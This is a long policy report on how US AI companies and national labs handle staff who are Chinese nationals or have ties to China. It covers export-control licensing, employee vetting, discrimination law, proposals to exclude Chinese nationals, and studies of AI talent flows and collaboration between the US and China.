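The US government's account of the advisory, as published by Tulsa Today, urges companies to review their legal exposure, assess the risks to employees and take legal advice before authorising travel to China. The advisory does not require companies to do anything, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. In a separate travel advisory (2026), issued on 19 October, the US State Department had already told Americans to exercise increased caution in mainland China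 because of exit bans and the risk of wrongful detention.

The timing of the warning made some people suspicious, because Nvidia's chief executive was about to testify to Congress and President Trump was due to host Xi Jinping in Miami two weeks later. A senior State Department official told reporters that the warning was unrelated to either event and followed a review of changes in Chinese law, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (2026) and China Money Network.

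The American account mostly matches the decrees, but it makes the exit bans sound broader than they are. It says Decree 841 authorises the bans for Chinese citizens who violate export-control or technology-transfer rules, and omits the condition that the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. That condition is vague, so it may not protect many people.

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory on 1 December as a smear and interference in the country's internal affairs. It said the decrees were defensive and aimed at no particular country, and that American export controls, sanctions and investment limits were the real source of risk for business. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026) reports that the ministry cited a 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council. Of the American companies that answered, 92% were profitable in China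 and 95% considered their operations there important to staying competitive.

Those figures show why companies stay in China, but a profitable business there can still have engineers who cannot leave. The ministry is more persuasive about the source of the conflict, since China would have little to punish under Decree 835 if foreign governments did not try to control what happens in China. But China's own technology controls have other aims. On the day the ministry replied, new rules took effect requiring Chinese companies to report investments abroad at least ten working days in advance, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

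The ministry also said that foreign companies that obey Chinese law have no reason to worry. That assurance is little help to an employer that may have to break US law to obey Chinese law. The US government's advisory warned companies that China might punish them for following American export rules, but it did not relax any of those rules.

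## Vetting employees who have moved from China or keep ties there

An engineer who moves from Shanghai to Vancouver or San Francisco is no longer subject to the rules that depend on being in China. But the engineer is still a Chinese citizen, probably has parents in China and will want to visit them. Employers try to manage the remaining risk by vetting, which means checking someone's background, contacts and finances before giving them access to sensitive work, and sometimes again later.

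### What changes when an engineer moves

The effect of a move depends on the engineer's immigration status as well as the destination. The table assumes that an American company's own North American office employs the engineer after the move.

| Status | Controlled commercial technology | US data-security rule | Duty to assist Chinese intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Export to China | Covered person | Applies |
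| Chinese citizen in Vancouver | May need a licence or an exemption | Normally outside the rule | Applies |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa in San Francisco | Deemed export to China | Normally outside the rule | Applies |
| Chinese citizen with a green card in San Francisco | No licence needed | Normally outside the rule | Applies |
| Naturalised Canadian in Vancouver | Counts as Canadian | Normally outside the rule | Does not apply |
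| Naturalised American in San Francisco | No licence needed | Normally outside the rule | Does not apply |

China does not recognise dual nationality, so a citizen who settles abroad and naturalises there loses Chinese nationality. The National Intelligence Law, as worded, then no longer applies to that person, because it places its duty on citizens. Naturalising makes less difference to access to military technology, because the US State Department's rules count every citizenship a person has ever held.

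An engineer born in China can spend years on a work visa before getting a green card, because US law caps each country's share of employment-based green cards and the queue for Chinese-born applicants is often long.

When engineers move from China, their parents usually stay there. Folha de S.Paulo's *Empresas do Vale do Silício reforçam segurança após casos de espionagem chinesa* (2024) quotes Bill Priestap, a former FBI counterintelligence chief who now advises companies, as saying that ties to certain countries can leave employees open to exploitation even if they mean their employer no harm. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may therefore be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has left China.

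### Checks that increase with access

The access tiers that Khawam and Schnabel proposed in Just Security in July 2026 each come with a matching level of vetting.

For most staff, the employer would check only their immigration status and whether their names appear on government lists of restricted people and organisations. These checks show whether the employer may need an export licence, but they won't identify someone under pressure who has never come to a government's attention.

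Employees who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also face a review of their "substantive contacts", a term from the State Department's rules on military technology. Under those rules, nationality alone does not bar a person from access, but for some transfers the employer must either rely on a clearance from the host government or look for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. These signs include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties there.

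If applied literally, a rule that flags continuing contact with Chinese citizens or regular travel to China would cover almost anyone who grew up in Shanghai, because weekly calls to a parent and trips home every Lunar New Year would count. The reviewer has to find out more, for example whether a relative works for a security agency, whether anyone in China has asked about the employee's job, or whether the employee has income there. Even a careful review will be more intrusive for these employees than for colleagues without ties to China.

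The Commerce Department has a similar test for releases of technology outside the United States, and an employer in Vancouver may be able to use it instead of applying for a licence. But under the rule, substantive contacts in an arms-embargoed country such as China create a presumption that an employee is a risk, so the family ties that make vetting necessary can also make the exemption hard to use.

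The strictest checks would cover the few people who can move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards. For them, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting the US government's security clearance guidelines, which consider factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Each person would complete a detailed questionnaire and then undergo continuous vetting, in which the employer keeps checking for new warning signs after granting access.

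Continuous vetting matters because people's circumstances change. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, three years before a Chinese start-up offered him a job, so a background check at hiring could not have found that connection. A later review might have found it by comparing his long stay in China with what he had told Google about outside work.

### Licences for people who pass

A Chinese citizen on a work visa who passes every vetting check must still not access controlled technology until the government approves an individual licence application.

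Approval can come with conditions, such as keeping the engineer's account out of certain folders and logging every file the engineer opens. The licence covers only the technology named in the application, so the company may have to apply and wait again if the engineer moves to another project.

Licence exceptions for citizens of some partner countries depend on country groups that the Commerce Department defines, and China is not in the relevant groups. An individual Chinese engineer cannot qualify by having a clean record, because the exceptions reflect how the US government sees the country. China's exclusion affects AI companies especially badly because China is the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad.

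The State Department's policy is to deny Chinese nationals licences for military technology. Just Security therefore suggests that companies keep these employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as certain chemical and biological tests, and let them use the models for other work. This would have little effect on a language researcher, but it could rule out much of a safety-testing specialist's job.

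### What AI companies do

Folha de S.Paulo cited people at Google and OpenAI who said the companies had stepped up staff screening by June 2024. The venture-capital firm Sequoia encouraged some of the start-ups it funds to do the same. Google said only that it had strict safeguards against theft, and OpenAI did not comment.

OpenAI tightened its controls again in 2025. In July, the Financial Times reported that the company had strengthened staff vetting and expanded "information tenting", which allows only people assigned to a project to discuss it. It had also put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, kept some technology on offline computers and blocked outgoing internet connections unless someone approved them. The changes sped up after DeepSeek released a competing model in January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building that model partly by distillation.

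In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. By November 2026, OpenAI's offices had "tented spaces", turnstiles, and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms, according to Constantin. Meta puts its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

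Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors them for insider risk. Some of its recruits from US intelligence work in "internal risk" roles, watching its employees. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says that people have sought jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to try. It also warns that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they are hired. Searching restricted-party lists does little to catch applicants with false identities, because they can choose names with clean records.

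AI companies have published much less about travel to China. The clearest example is Google's automatic restriction on network access for employees there, which the Ding indictment revealed. Companies in other industries commonly lend travellers a laptop with no sensitive files. This protects the company if border officials inspect the laptop, and it prevents accidental export of controlled technology.

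A loan laptop does not protect what the traveller knows. An engineer visiting parents in Shanghai is back within reach of Chinese officials, who can ask questions or stop the engineer from leaving. Employers therefore have good reason to ask about trips in advance and talk to staff afterwards. But if staff can lose a project because of a trip home, some will stop mentioning their trips, and the company will know less about staff travel than it did before.

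The 2026 advice about strangers applies to employees of every nationality. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario from OpenAI's training in which a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually asks about work. World Journal's *黃仁勳防諜效應* instead presents this as a real event.

OpenAI also tells staff to shield their screens on public transport, wipe whiteboards after meetings and watch for eavesdroppers in cafés, according to NDTV Profit's *Sex, Bribes And Spies*. It asks them not to wear its logo outside the office. Anthropic has banned almost all branded goods and tells employees to hide their badges when they leave the office, World Journal reports.

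IANS, citing the New York Times, reports that some companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. Such a rule would probably be unlawful in California, which prohibits employers from discriminating by sex or marital status. It would also not address bribery or threats to an employee's family.

### Discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits American employers from discriminating by national origin, including ancestry, when they vet people. It protects a Chinese American born in Ohio as well as an engineer who has just arrived from Shanghai.

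The Immigration and Nationality Act separately prohibits discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders, but not people on work visas. A company can therefore refuse to sponsor any visas. Its position is weaker if it sponsors Indian engineers but automatically rejects Chinese ones, because that looks like a choice based on national origin. It could argue that only the Chinese engineers need a licence, but that defence works only for jobs that involve controlled technology.

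Both laws allow exceptions for security. Employers may treat people differently by citizenship when a law, regulation or government contract requires it, and Title VII has an exception for jobs with certain official security requirements. A company's general unease about China does not meet either condition.

In 2019 Honda Aircraft agreed to pay about $44,600 to settle US Justice Department claims over job advertisements that accepted only US citizens and, in some cases, green-card holders. The company had misunderstood export rules, which treat refugees and people granted asylum like citizens for this purpose.

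General Motors paid $365,000 in a 2023 settlement. It had combined its export-control check with its check of new employees' right to work, which led it to require green-card holders to show a foreign passport. An employer can avoid that mistake by keeping the two checks separate and asking only for the information each one needs.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the Justice Department. The department sued SpaceX in August 2023, accusing the company of using export rules as a reason not to hire refugees and people granted asylum, and dropped the case in February 2025, although the law had not changed.

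Vetting employees by their access is much safer legally than vetting them by origin. A company can point to the job as the reason for a review if the review covers everyone who can copy model weights, but not if it covers only staff with Chinese names. Moving a team to Vancouver does not remove the legal risk, because British Columbia's Human Rights Code prohibits employers from discriminating by ancestry or place of origin.

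### California's rules on background reports

Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports. Before an employer obtains a report from an outside firm, it must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers and get their written permission. The person can also ask for a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, told senators that these duties can keep companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the job candidate, according to Just Security. A recruit working for a foreign intelligence service could learn from the copy what the investigators had missed.

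The law mainly covers reports from outside firms, however, so a company that uses its own investigators avoids many of the duties, though it generally has to share certain public records it finds. The disclosure and permission rules also have an exception for investigations into suspected misconduct. The right to a copy protects honest applicants, who may be the only people able to point out that an investigator has confused them with someone of the same name.

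Lyons (2026) pointed out a more basic problem in *Written Testimony*: no law requires people to disclose membership of a foreign talent programme. An employer may have no way of knowing that a new engineer receives a second salary from a body linked to the Chinese military. A better background report will not help if the information is in China and nobody there will release it.

### What NSPM-11 offers

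The US government may know things that a private investigator cannot find out. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies by 3 October. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint security tests and help with personnel vetting.

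Companies can decline the offer, and the memorandum does not require the agencies to include vetting in any partnership. It also sets no standard for who should pass and makes the work subject to available funding.

Khawam and Schnabel think this help could avoid part of the California problem, because the government would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access. They also suggest that Congress override the state's procedural rules for a small set of sensitive AI jobs.

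Such a system could be unfair to the engineer. When the government denies someone a security clearance, that person normally receives written reasons and can appeal. An engineer who loses a project because of a secret recommendation might get no reasons or appeal, and the memorandum creates no right to challenge the recommendation. Companies would also find it hard to ignore a negative recommendation, even if it was based on little more than a relative's job.

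*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed giving AI developers more access to government vetting programmes. The proposal was part of a voluntary approach to security, which the paper rated below three alternatives with common standards because it would leave protection uneven between companies.

### The case for excluding Chinese nationals

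Some senators believe vetting cannot work well enough at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which research subjects from nuclear weapons to AI. In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the department to bar Chinese nationals from every laboratory site and from laboratory information and technology. According to their letter, in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026) from Senator Tom Cotton's office, about 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval for access in fiscal 2024, not counting green-card holders.

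The defence law for fiscal 2025 already bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from entering the three nuclear-weapons laboratories without a waiver. The GATE Act, which Cotton introduced in March 2025, would extend this restriction to all the national laboratories and add Cuba to the list. *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office, said in June that Democrats were blocking the bill in committee. A House version followed in August, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

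The senators' first reason is that more Chinese nationals come than counterintelligence staff can vet. A letter published by Senator Mike Lee's office (2026) counts about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees in fiscal 2025. These numbers support hiring more investigators or admitting fewer people, but they do not require a complete ban. Even under the GATE Act, officials would still have to investigate waiver applications.

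The senators also argue that China hides people's links to the Communist Party, so vetting will miss them. Lyons's evidence supports this, and it is probably their best point. A ban on Chinese citizens would stop hidden recruits who hold Chinese passports, but not those who have naturalised elsewhere or were never Chinese citizens.

Finally, Senators Cotton and Lee say that Beijing can force an honest scientist to hand over what they know. They wrote in June that Chinese law obliges every citizen, wherever they live, to cooperate with intelligence services on demand. The law's meaning is disputed, and theirs is the broad reading. In practice, China's leverage over someone in California usually comes from their relatives in China, and citizenship is only a rough guide to who has relatives there.

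The senators' position on green-card holders is unclear. In the transcript of a February 2025 hearing, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), Cotton said he was not talking about people who had become citizens or permanent residents. But the January 2026 letter describes Chinese citizens with green cards as an additional, uncounted part of the problem. Chinese law makes no exception for them, so the argument based on that law applies to them too.

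### The case for judging conduct

Khawam and Schnabel want access to depend on an individual's contacts and conduct, except where the law requires a licence. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, also told the 2025 hearing that security rules should focus on behaviour. But she agreed that Chinese nationals at the laboratories can come under immense pressure from Beijing. She proposed clear rules for visiting researchers, with faster approval for those who accept them. In her view, ignoring the problem and shutting everyone out would both benefit China.

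Conduct plausibly predicts theft better than nationality does, but nobody has published the data needed to show it. Those data would include how many employees of each nationality had access to secrets, how many stole them and what warning signs they showed. Conduct can also reveal a threat too late. Google missed Ding's uploads, a very clear sign, for a year.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees with ties to China, two of whom would leak secrets. A review that catches 80% of leakers and flags 5% of everyone else would probably catch one or both leakers, but it would also wrongly flag about 50 other people. Excluding all 1,000 would stop both leakers but also remove 998 people who would have done nothing wrong.

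The review is the better choice if the company responds to a flag with closer logging or a conversation. It looks much worse if the company dismisses everyone it flags, since nearly all of them are innocent. Exclusion makes most sense for the very few jobs in which a single leak would be disastrous and other people could easily do the work.

The other objection to exclusion is that it drives talent away. Senator Angus King asked at the hearing what scientific breakthroughs a total ban would prevent. Geraldine Richmond, a former Energy Department under secretary, said that 88% of Chinese citizens who graduate in the United States are still there after five years, and 81% after ten. The figures suggest that most want to build careers there. They don't show how many would leave if employers shut them out, because they come from a period when these graduates could find work.

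Senator Bill Cassidy recalled a scientist who lost his chance to work in the United States over security concerns and went on to help build China's missile programme. He was evidently describing Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California who lost his clearance in 1950 and returned to China in 1955. The case of one extraordinary engineer doesn't show how most people would react, but it does show that excluding people can send their knowledge to the country the exclusion was meant to keep it from.

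### From national laboratories to companies

In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that they asked how each company vets people with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employs and how many of those have such access. Banks has also backed a provision in the annual defence bill that would require AI companies with government contracts to report possible insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

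The argument for exclusion is harder to apply to a company. The government can decide who enters its laboratories, but a private employer that chose to bar Chinese nationals would risk discrimination claims. Congress could remove much of that risk by requiring the ban, and export orders like the June 2026 letters to Anthropic can have a similar effect for a particular model.

Nationality would also have been the wrong test for Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room at OpenAI. His arrest alarmed the industry more than any other case that autumn, and the advocacy group Humans First responded by calling for more scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen with a green card, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*, so neither a ban on Chinese nationals nor the GATE Act's longer list of countries would have kept him out.

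## Effects on talent and research collaboration

Opponents of excluding Chinese nationals argue that it sends talent to China, but the case of one rocket scientist in 1955 is not enough to show whether they are right. The larger studies examine where people go, whether they keep working with colleagues in the other country, and who gains. A loss on one of these measures can accompany a gain on another. For example, an engineer may leave Microsoft's Beijing laboratory for a Chinese competitor and still write papers with former colleagues that help both employers.

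Most of these studies cover universities or Chinese-born researchers already living in the United States. Very few cover American companies' employees in China, so the results may not reflect how those employees behave.

### Where China-educated researchers work

The most widely used figures come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo based on researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers with 867 authors from 2022, which MacroPolo compared with 175 papers and 675 authors from 2019. Staff searched LinkedIn and personal websites to find where each author had studied and was working. The tracker treats the country of an author's first degree as their country of origin, so it counts a Chinese citizen who went to college in Toronto as Canadian.

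According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the share of authors with first degrees from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. The margin of error is seven percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. The share of authors working outside their home country fell by 13 percentage points over the same period, to 42%.

MacroPolo treats everyone in these samples as roughly the top 20% of the field. It also tracks a much smaller group, researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, as the top 2%. Secondary accounts do not always specify which group they are describing. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) puts the share of elite AI researchers from India and China together at about a third. That figure cannot refer to the larger group, because China alone accounted for 47% of it.

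MacroPolo has since closed, but The Economist applied its method to 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025. The table combines the three samples. In the last row, the 2019 entry also draws on Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and the 2022 entry also draws on KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
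|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | Almost 4,000 |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| China-educated authors who remained in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| China-educated share of authors at US institutions | 27% | 38% | About 35% |

China now keeps a much larger share of the researchers it educates, yet American institutions depend on these researchers at least as much as they did in 2019. Both can be true because the field grew so fast. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, and the average paper had more authors in 2025. China-educated researchers at US institutions fell from about 16% of all authors to about 11% over that period, but their number probably rose a good deal.

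Measuring talent by conference papers may exaggerate China's lead. The Economist points out that scientists in China often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in laboratories that publish little. The count also misses movement between employers inside China, so a researcher in Beijing who left Microsoft for Alibaba would not change the figures.

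Comparisons with 2026 will be harder. That year NeurIPS appeared to bar Chinese organisations on US sanctions lists, then reversed the decision four days later and apologised. The organisers said they had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that CAST, an influential Chinese science association, still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing scientists' work. If fewer authors from China appear in that year's sample, they may have sent their papers elsewhere.

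### How many stay in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace tracked 100 authors from MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had undergraduate degrees from China and were at US institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

The Carnegie study has no comparison group, but its result can be compared with an earlier figure. *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites a finding that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years. The Carnegie sample had only 100 people, so chance alone could move its 87% result by about seven points either way, and the difference is no real evidence of a decline.

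The sample's main weakness is that everyone in it had already moved to the United States by 2019. It therefore excludes people who later decided against moving, such as a student at Tsinghua University in Beijing who chose in 2021 not to apply to Stanford. The rising share of researchers who remain in China suggests that many made that choice.

The number of people who leave can also understate the loss. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. American start-ups now build products on those models, so the United States has recovered at least some of the benefit of his training.

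The Economist reports a higher rate of return. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 28% were back in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. This figure covers people who studied in any foreign country and includes recent graduates, so it is consistent with Carnegie's. It may be too high, since a researcher who joined OpenAI and stopped publishing would drop out of the sample. But the eventual rate could rise, because China AI Atlas, a project that maps researchers' careers, notes that recent groups of graduates are very large and that many have not yet had to choose whether to return.

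### DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025), Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of the 223 researchers named on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Only 24% had any ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there.

The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026, after two more papers had brought the total to 356 authors. The researchers could establish affiliations for 271 of them. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, slightly below the 55.2% of a year earlier. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The 80 who had held an American affiliation were the most cited group, and most of them now work in China.

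Johnston and Zegart started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so the many Chinese researchers who settled in California had little chance of entering the sample. The 70.3% is therefore not a return rate. The finding that a longer stay in the United States did not make people less likely to return is also weakly supported, because only 13 authors had spent five years or more there.

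The studies are much better evidence that a Chinese company can build a leading model mostly with people who trained in China. More than half of the authors with known careers would have been unaffected by American limits on visas or laboratory access. The headline figures do not show how many authors had worked for an American employer in China, the experience that restrictions on China-based staff would affect.

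### Turnover at Microsoft in China

Microsoft has the best public numbers on staff in China. Its yearly turnover there fell from about 17% in the mid-2010s, when domestic competitors were trying to poach its staff, to below 10%. In a workforce of 9,000, that would mean at least 630 fewer departures a year. Alain Crozier, its former head in China, attributed the drop to new work for customers such as ByteDance and to the opportunities Microsoft offered staff around the world, according to Reuters.

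Crozier ran the China business only until 2021, so his explanation covers a period before most of the restrictions. Microsoft has published no later figure. Reuters reports that recent political pressures have made it harder for the company to keep people. The main evidence is that only about a third of the engineers accepted the 2024 relocation offer and that many senior engineers have left for Chinese universities and companies.

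One senior scientist, former Microsoft AI Asia head of generative AI Li Hongzhi, became a distinguished tenured professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, according to VnExpress International's *Microsoft loses senior scientist Li Hongzhi to China's Tongji University*. Li's reasons are not known, and senior scientists often have other offers regardless of their employer's policy.

At Nvidia, by contrast, turnover in China was only about 0.9% a year in early 2025, although the company has apparently never let its engineers there read the source code for its GPU circuits. Engineers evidently stay despite limited access if the job is attractive enough in other ways, and the rapid rise in Nvidia's share price must have helped. But engineers who lose access may react differently from those who never had it, so the low turnover is weak evidence of how the tighter limits of 2026 will affect retention.

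### The China Initiative and university scientists

In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute economic espionage, but it often pursued university scientists of Chinese origin who had failed to disclose links to China on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and two dozen were charged. The department dropped the programme's name in early 2022.

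Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to estimate how many Chinese-origin scientists returned to China each year. By 2018, the number of early-career scientists returning was four to five times its 2005–2010 level. It then rose faster, reaching five to six times that level by 2021 in most fields. The number was climbing well before the China Initiative, so the programme can explain at most the acceleration. Even after the increase, the returnees were a very small part of the Chinese-American scientific workforce.

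Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, 65% were worried about collaborating with China, and 42% were afraid to do research. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Scientists who felt strongly about the subject were probably more likely to answer, and Xie and colleagues warn that their method is likely to exaggerate the harm. Many scientists who think about leaving may also stay, since the Carnegie follow-up found only 13 departures among 100 AI researchers over six years.

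*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured how scientists' work changed after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began investigations in 2018. It compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Comparing how each group changed after 2018 removed the effect of anything that hit both groups equally.

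The scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2.1% fewer papers than they otherwise would have. Their raw average fell only slightly, from 5.9 papers a year to 5.8, while the other group's stayed at 3.0. Citations to their papers fell by about 10%. Interviews with 12 scientists pointed to lost NIH funding, fewer students from China and reluctance to start new projects with colleagues there.

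The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, which suggests that the investigations contributed to it. China's border closure, which lasted for much of the period, may also have played a part. A bigger problem is applying the study to AI companies, because it covers only the life sciences, where scientists rely on government grants and many need patients or samples from abroad, while a language-model researcher at Google needs neither.

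*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study, covering science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It uses public CVs to follow 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019, and a publications database to follow established researchers. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, relative to a comparison group. Those who entered were 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8% to 11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing, but researchers in China showed no similar decline.

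Flynn and colleagues think perceived hostility caused much of this, because the changes began around 2016, before the China Initiative. The changes also affected people with no professional ties to China, and enrolments fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states. The explanation is plausible, but the study treats speeches, policies and public opinion as a single event, so it cannot measure their separate effects. It also infers ethnicity from names and relies on CVs that people chose to post.

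The study also found that scientists in China cited American research less after 2016, especially recent work, while American citations of Chinese research stayed about the same. This may account for part of the 10% drop that Jia and colleagues found, since fewer citations from China would lower the citation counts of American papers even if their quality had not changed.

People in companies may react differently from academics. Sim and Hong (2025), cited by Flynn and colleagues, found that the tensions made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in the US private sector put more effort into their jobs. An engineer whose visa depends on an employer has good reason to work harder when deportation seems more likely, while a tenured professor can respond by not applying for a grant.

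Some of the evidence for an exodus is weaker than it looks. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) covered 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had taken up their posts since 2018, which the paper treats as a sign that tensions had driven out older colleagues. But the group had grown by about 10% a year, a rate that doubles its size in just over seven years, so about half the professors would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

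### Joint papers between the two countries

American and Chinese researchers wrote 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. American and British researchers, the next most productive pair, wrote 3,560.

Research collaboration between the United States and China has declined sharply since 2019 relative to the two countries' total output, according to The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The United States is still China's largest partner. The Strategist measures "collaboration intensity", the number of papers two countries write together divided by the average of their total outputs, because raw totals can hide a decline when the whole field is growing. For example, if two countries each publish 100,000 papers and share 5,000, the intensity is 5%. If each later publishes 200,000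 and they share 8,000, the intensity falls to 4% even though joint papers have risen by 60%.

A newer study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar change in 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They describe a peak in collaboration between 2017 and 2021, followed by a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. Their source, the Web of Science database, may not represent AI research well because much of the leading work appears at conferences, which such databases cover poorly.

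The cause is unclear from the trend alone. Political pressure could reduce joint work, but so could the growth of Chinese research, because a scientist in Shanghai with excellent colleagues nearby has less need of a partner in Boston.

The loss may matter more than it appears from the number of papers. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* bases the finding in its title on data about more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers. This finding does not prove that collaboration improves the work, since well-known researchers find foreign partners more easily and would attract attention anyway.

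### Papers that companies share with Chinese institutions

The company alphaXiv, which helps people follow new AI research, counted widely read papers that American companies had written with Chinese organisations since 2018. Microsoft had at least 92, more than any other company, and Meta had at least 28 (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, New York Times). These totals cover about seven years, so they do not show whether joint work fell as companies tightened their rules.

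*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) gives a better view over time. It uses author affiliations taken directly from 20,549 papers at two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. It classes 1,919 of the papers as joint work between a company and an academic institution. Microsoft Research Asia led all companies with 612 papers, ahead of Alibaba with 544. Eight of the ten most active academic partners were Chinese.

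Microsoft Research Asia was first in the rankings from 2011 to 2017. Alibaba overtook it in 2019 and 2021, but the laboratory was first again in 2023, the year after the chip controls began. The controls evidently did not stop it from publishing with universities. However, the data cover only two conferences and end before the large relocation offer of 2024.

Such counts can also make collaboration look more international than it is. A paper by Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and Tsinghua University counts as joint work between an American company and a Chinese university, although the authors may work in the same district. If Microsoft moved those researchers to Vancouver and they kept writing with Tsinghua, collaboration across the Pacific would increase, but the company's count would stay the same.

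### Who gained from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory

Deep residual networks are the laboratory's best-known result. Before 2015, adding layers to an already deep neural network often made it perform worse, even on the data used to train it. Four researchers in Beijing changed what each block of layers has to learn. If *x* is the block's input, the block calculates a correction *F(x)* and outputs *x + F(x)*. If a block can't improve its input, it can pass it on almost unchanged by keeping *F(x)* close to zero. With this shortcut, the team trained a network of 152 layers and won the main image-recognition contest of 2015.

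Microsoft published the method in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), and anyone could use it. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have the same kind of shortcut in every layer, so OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have all benefited from work that Microsoft paid for in Beijing.

The four authors' later careers support both sides of the argument about the laboratory. Kaiming He went to Facebook's AI laboratory in the United States and later to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, which develops self-driving technology in China. Other alumni became senior leaders at SenseTime and DeepSeek. Kai-Fu Lee, the laboratory's first head, founded the Chinese language-model company 01.AI in 2023.

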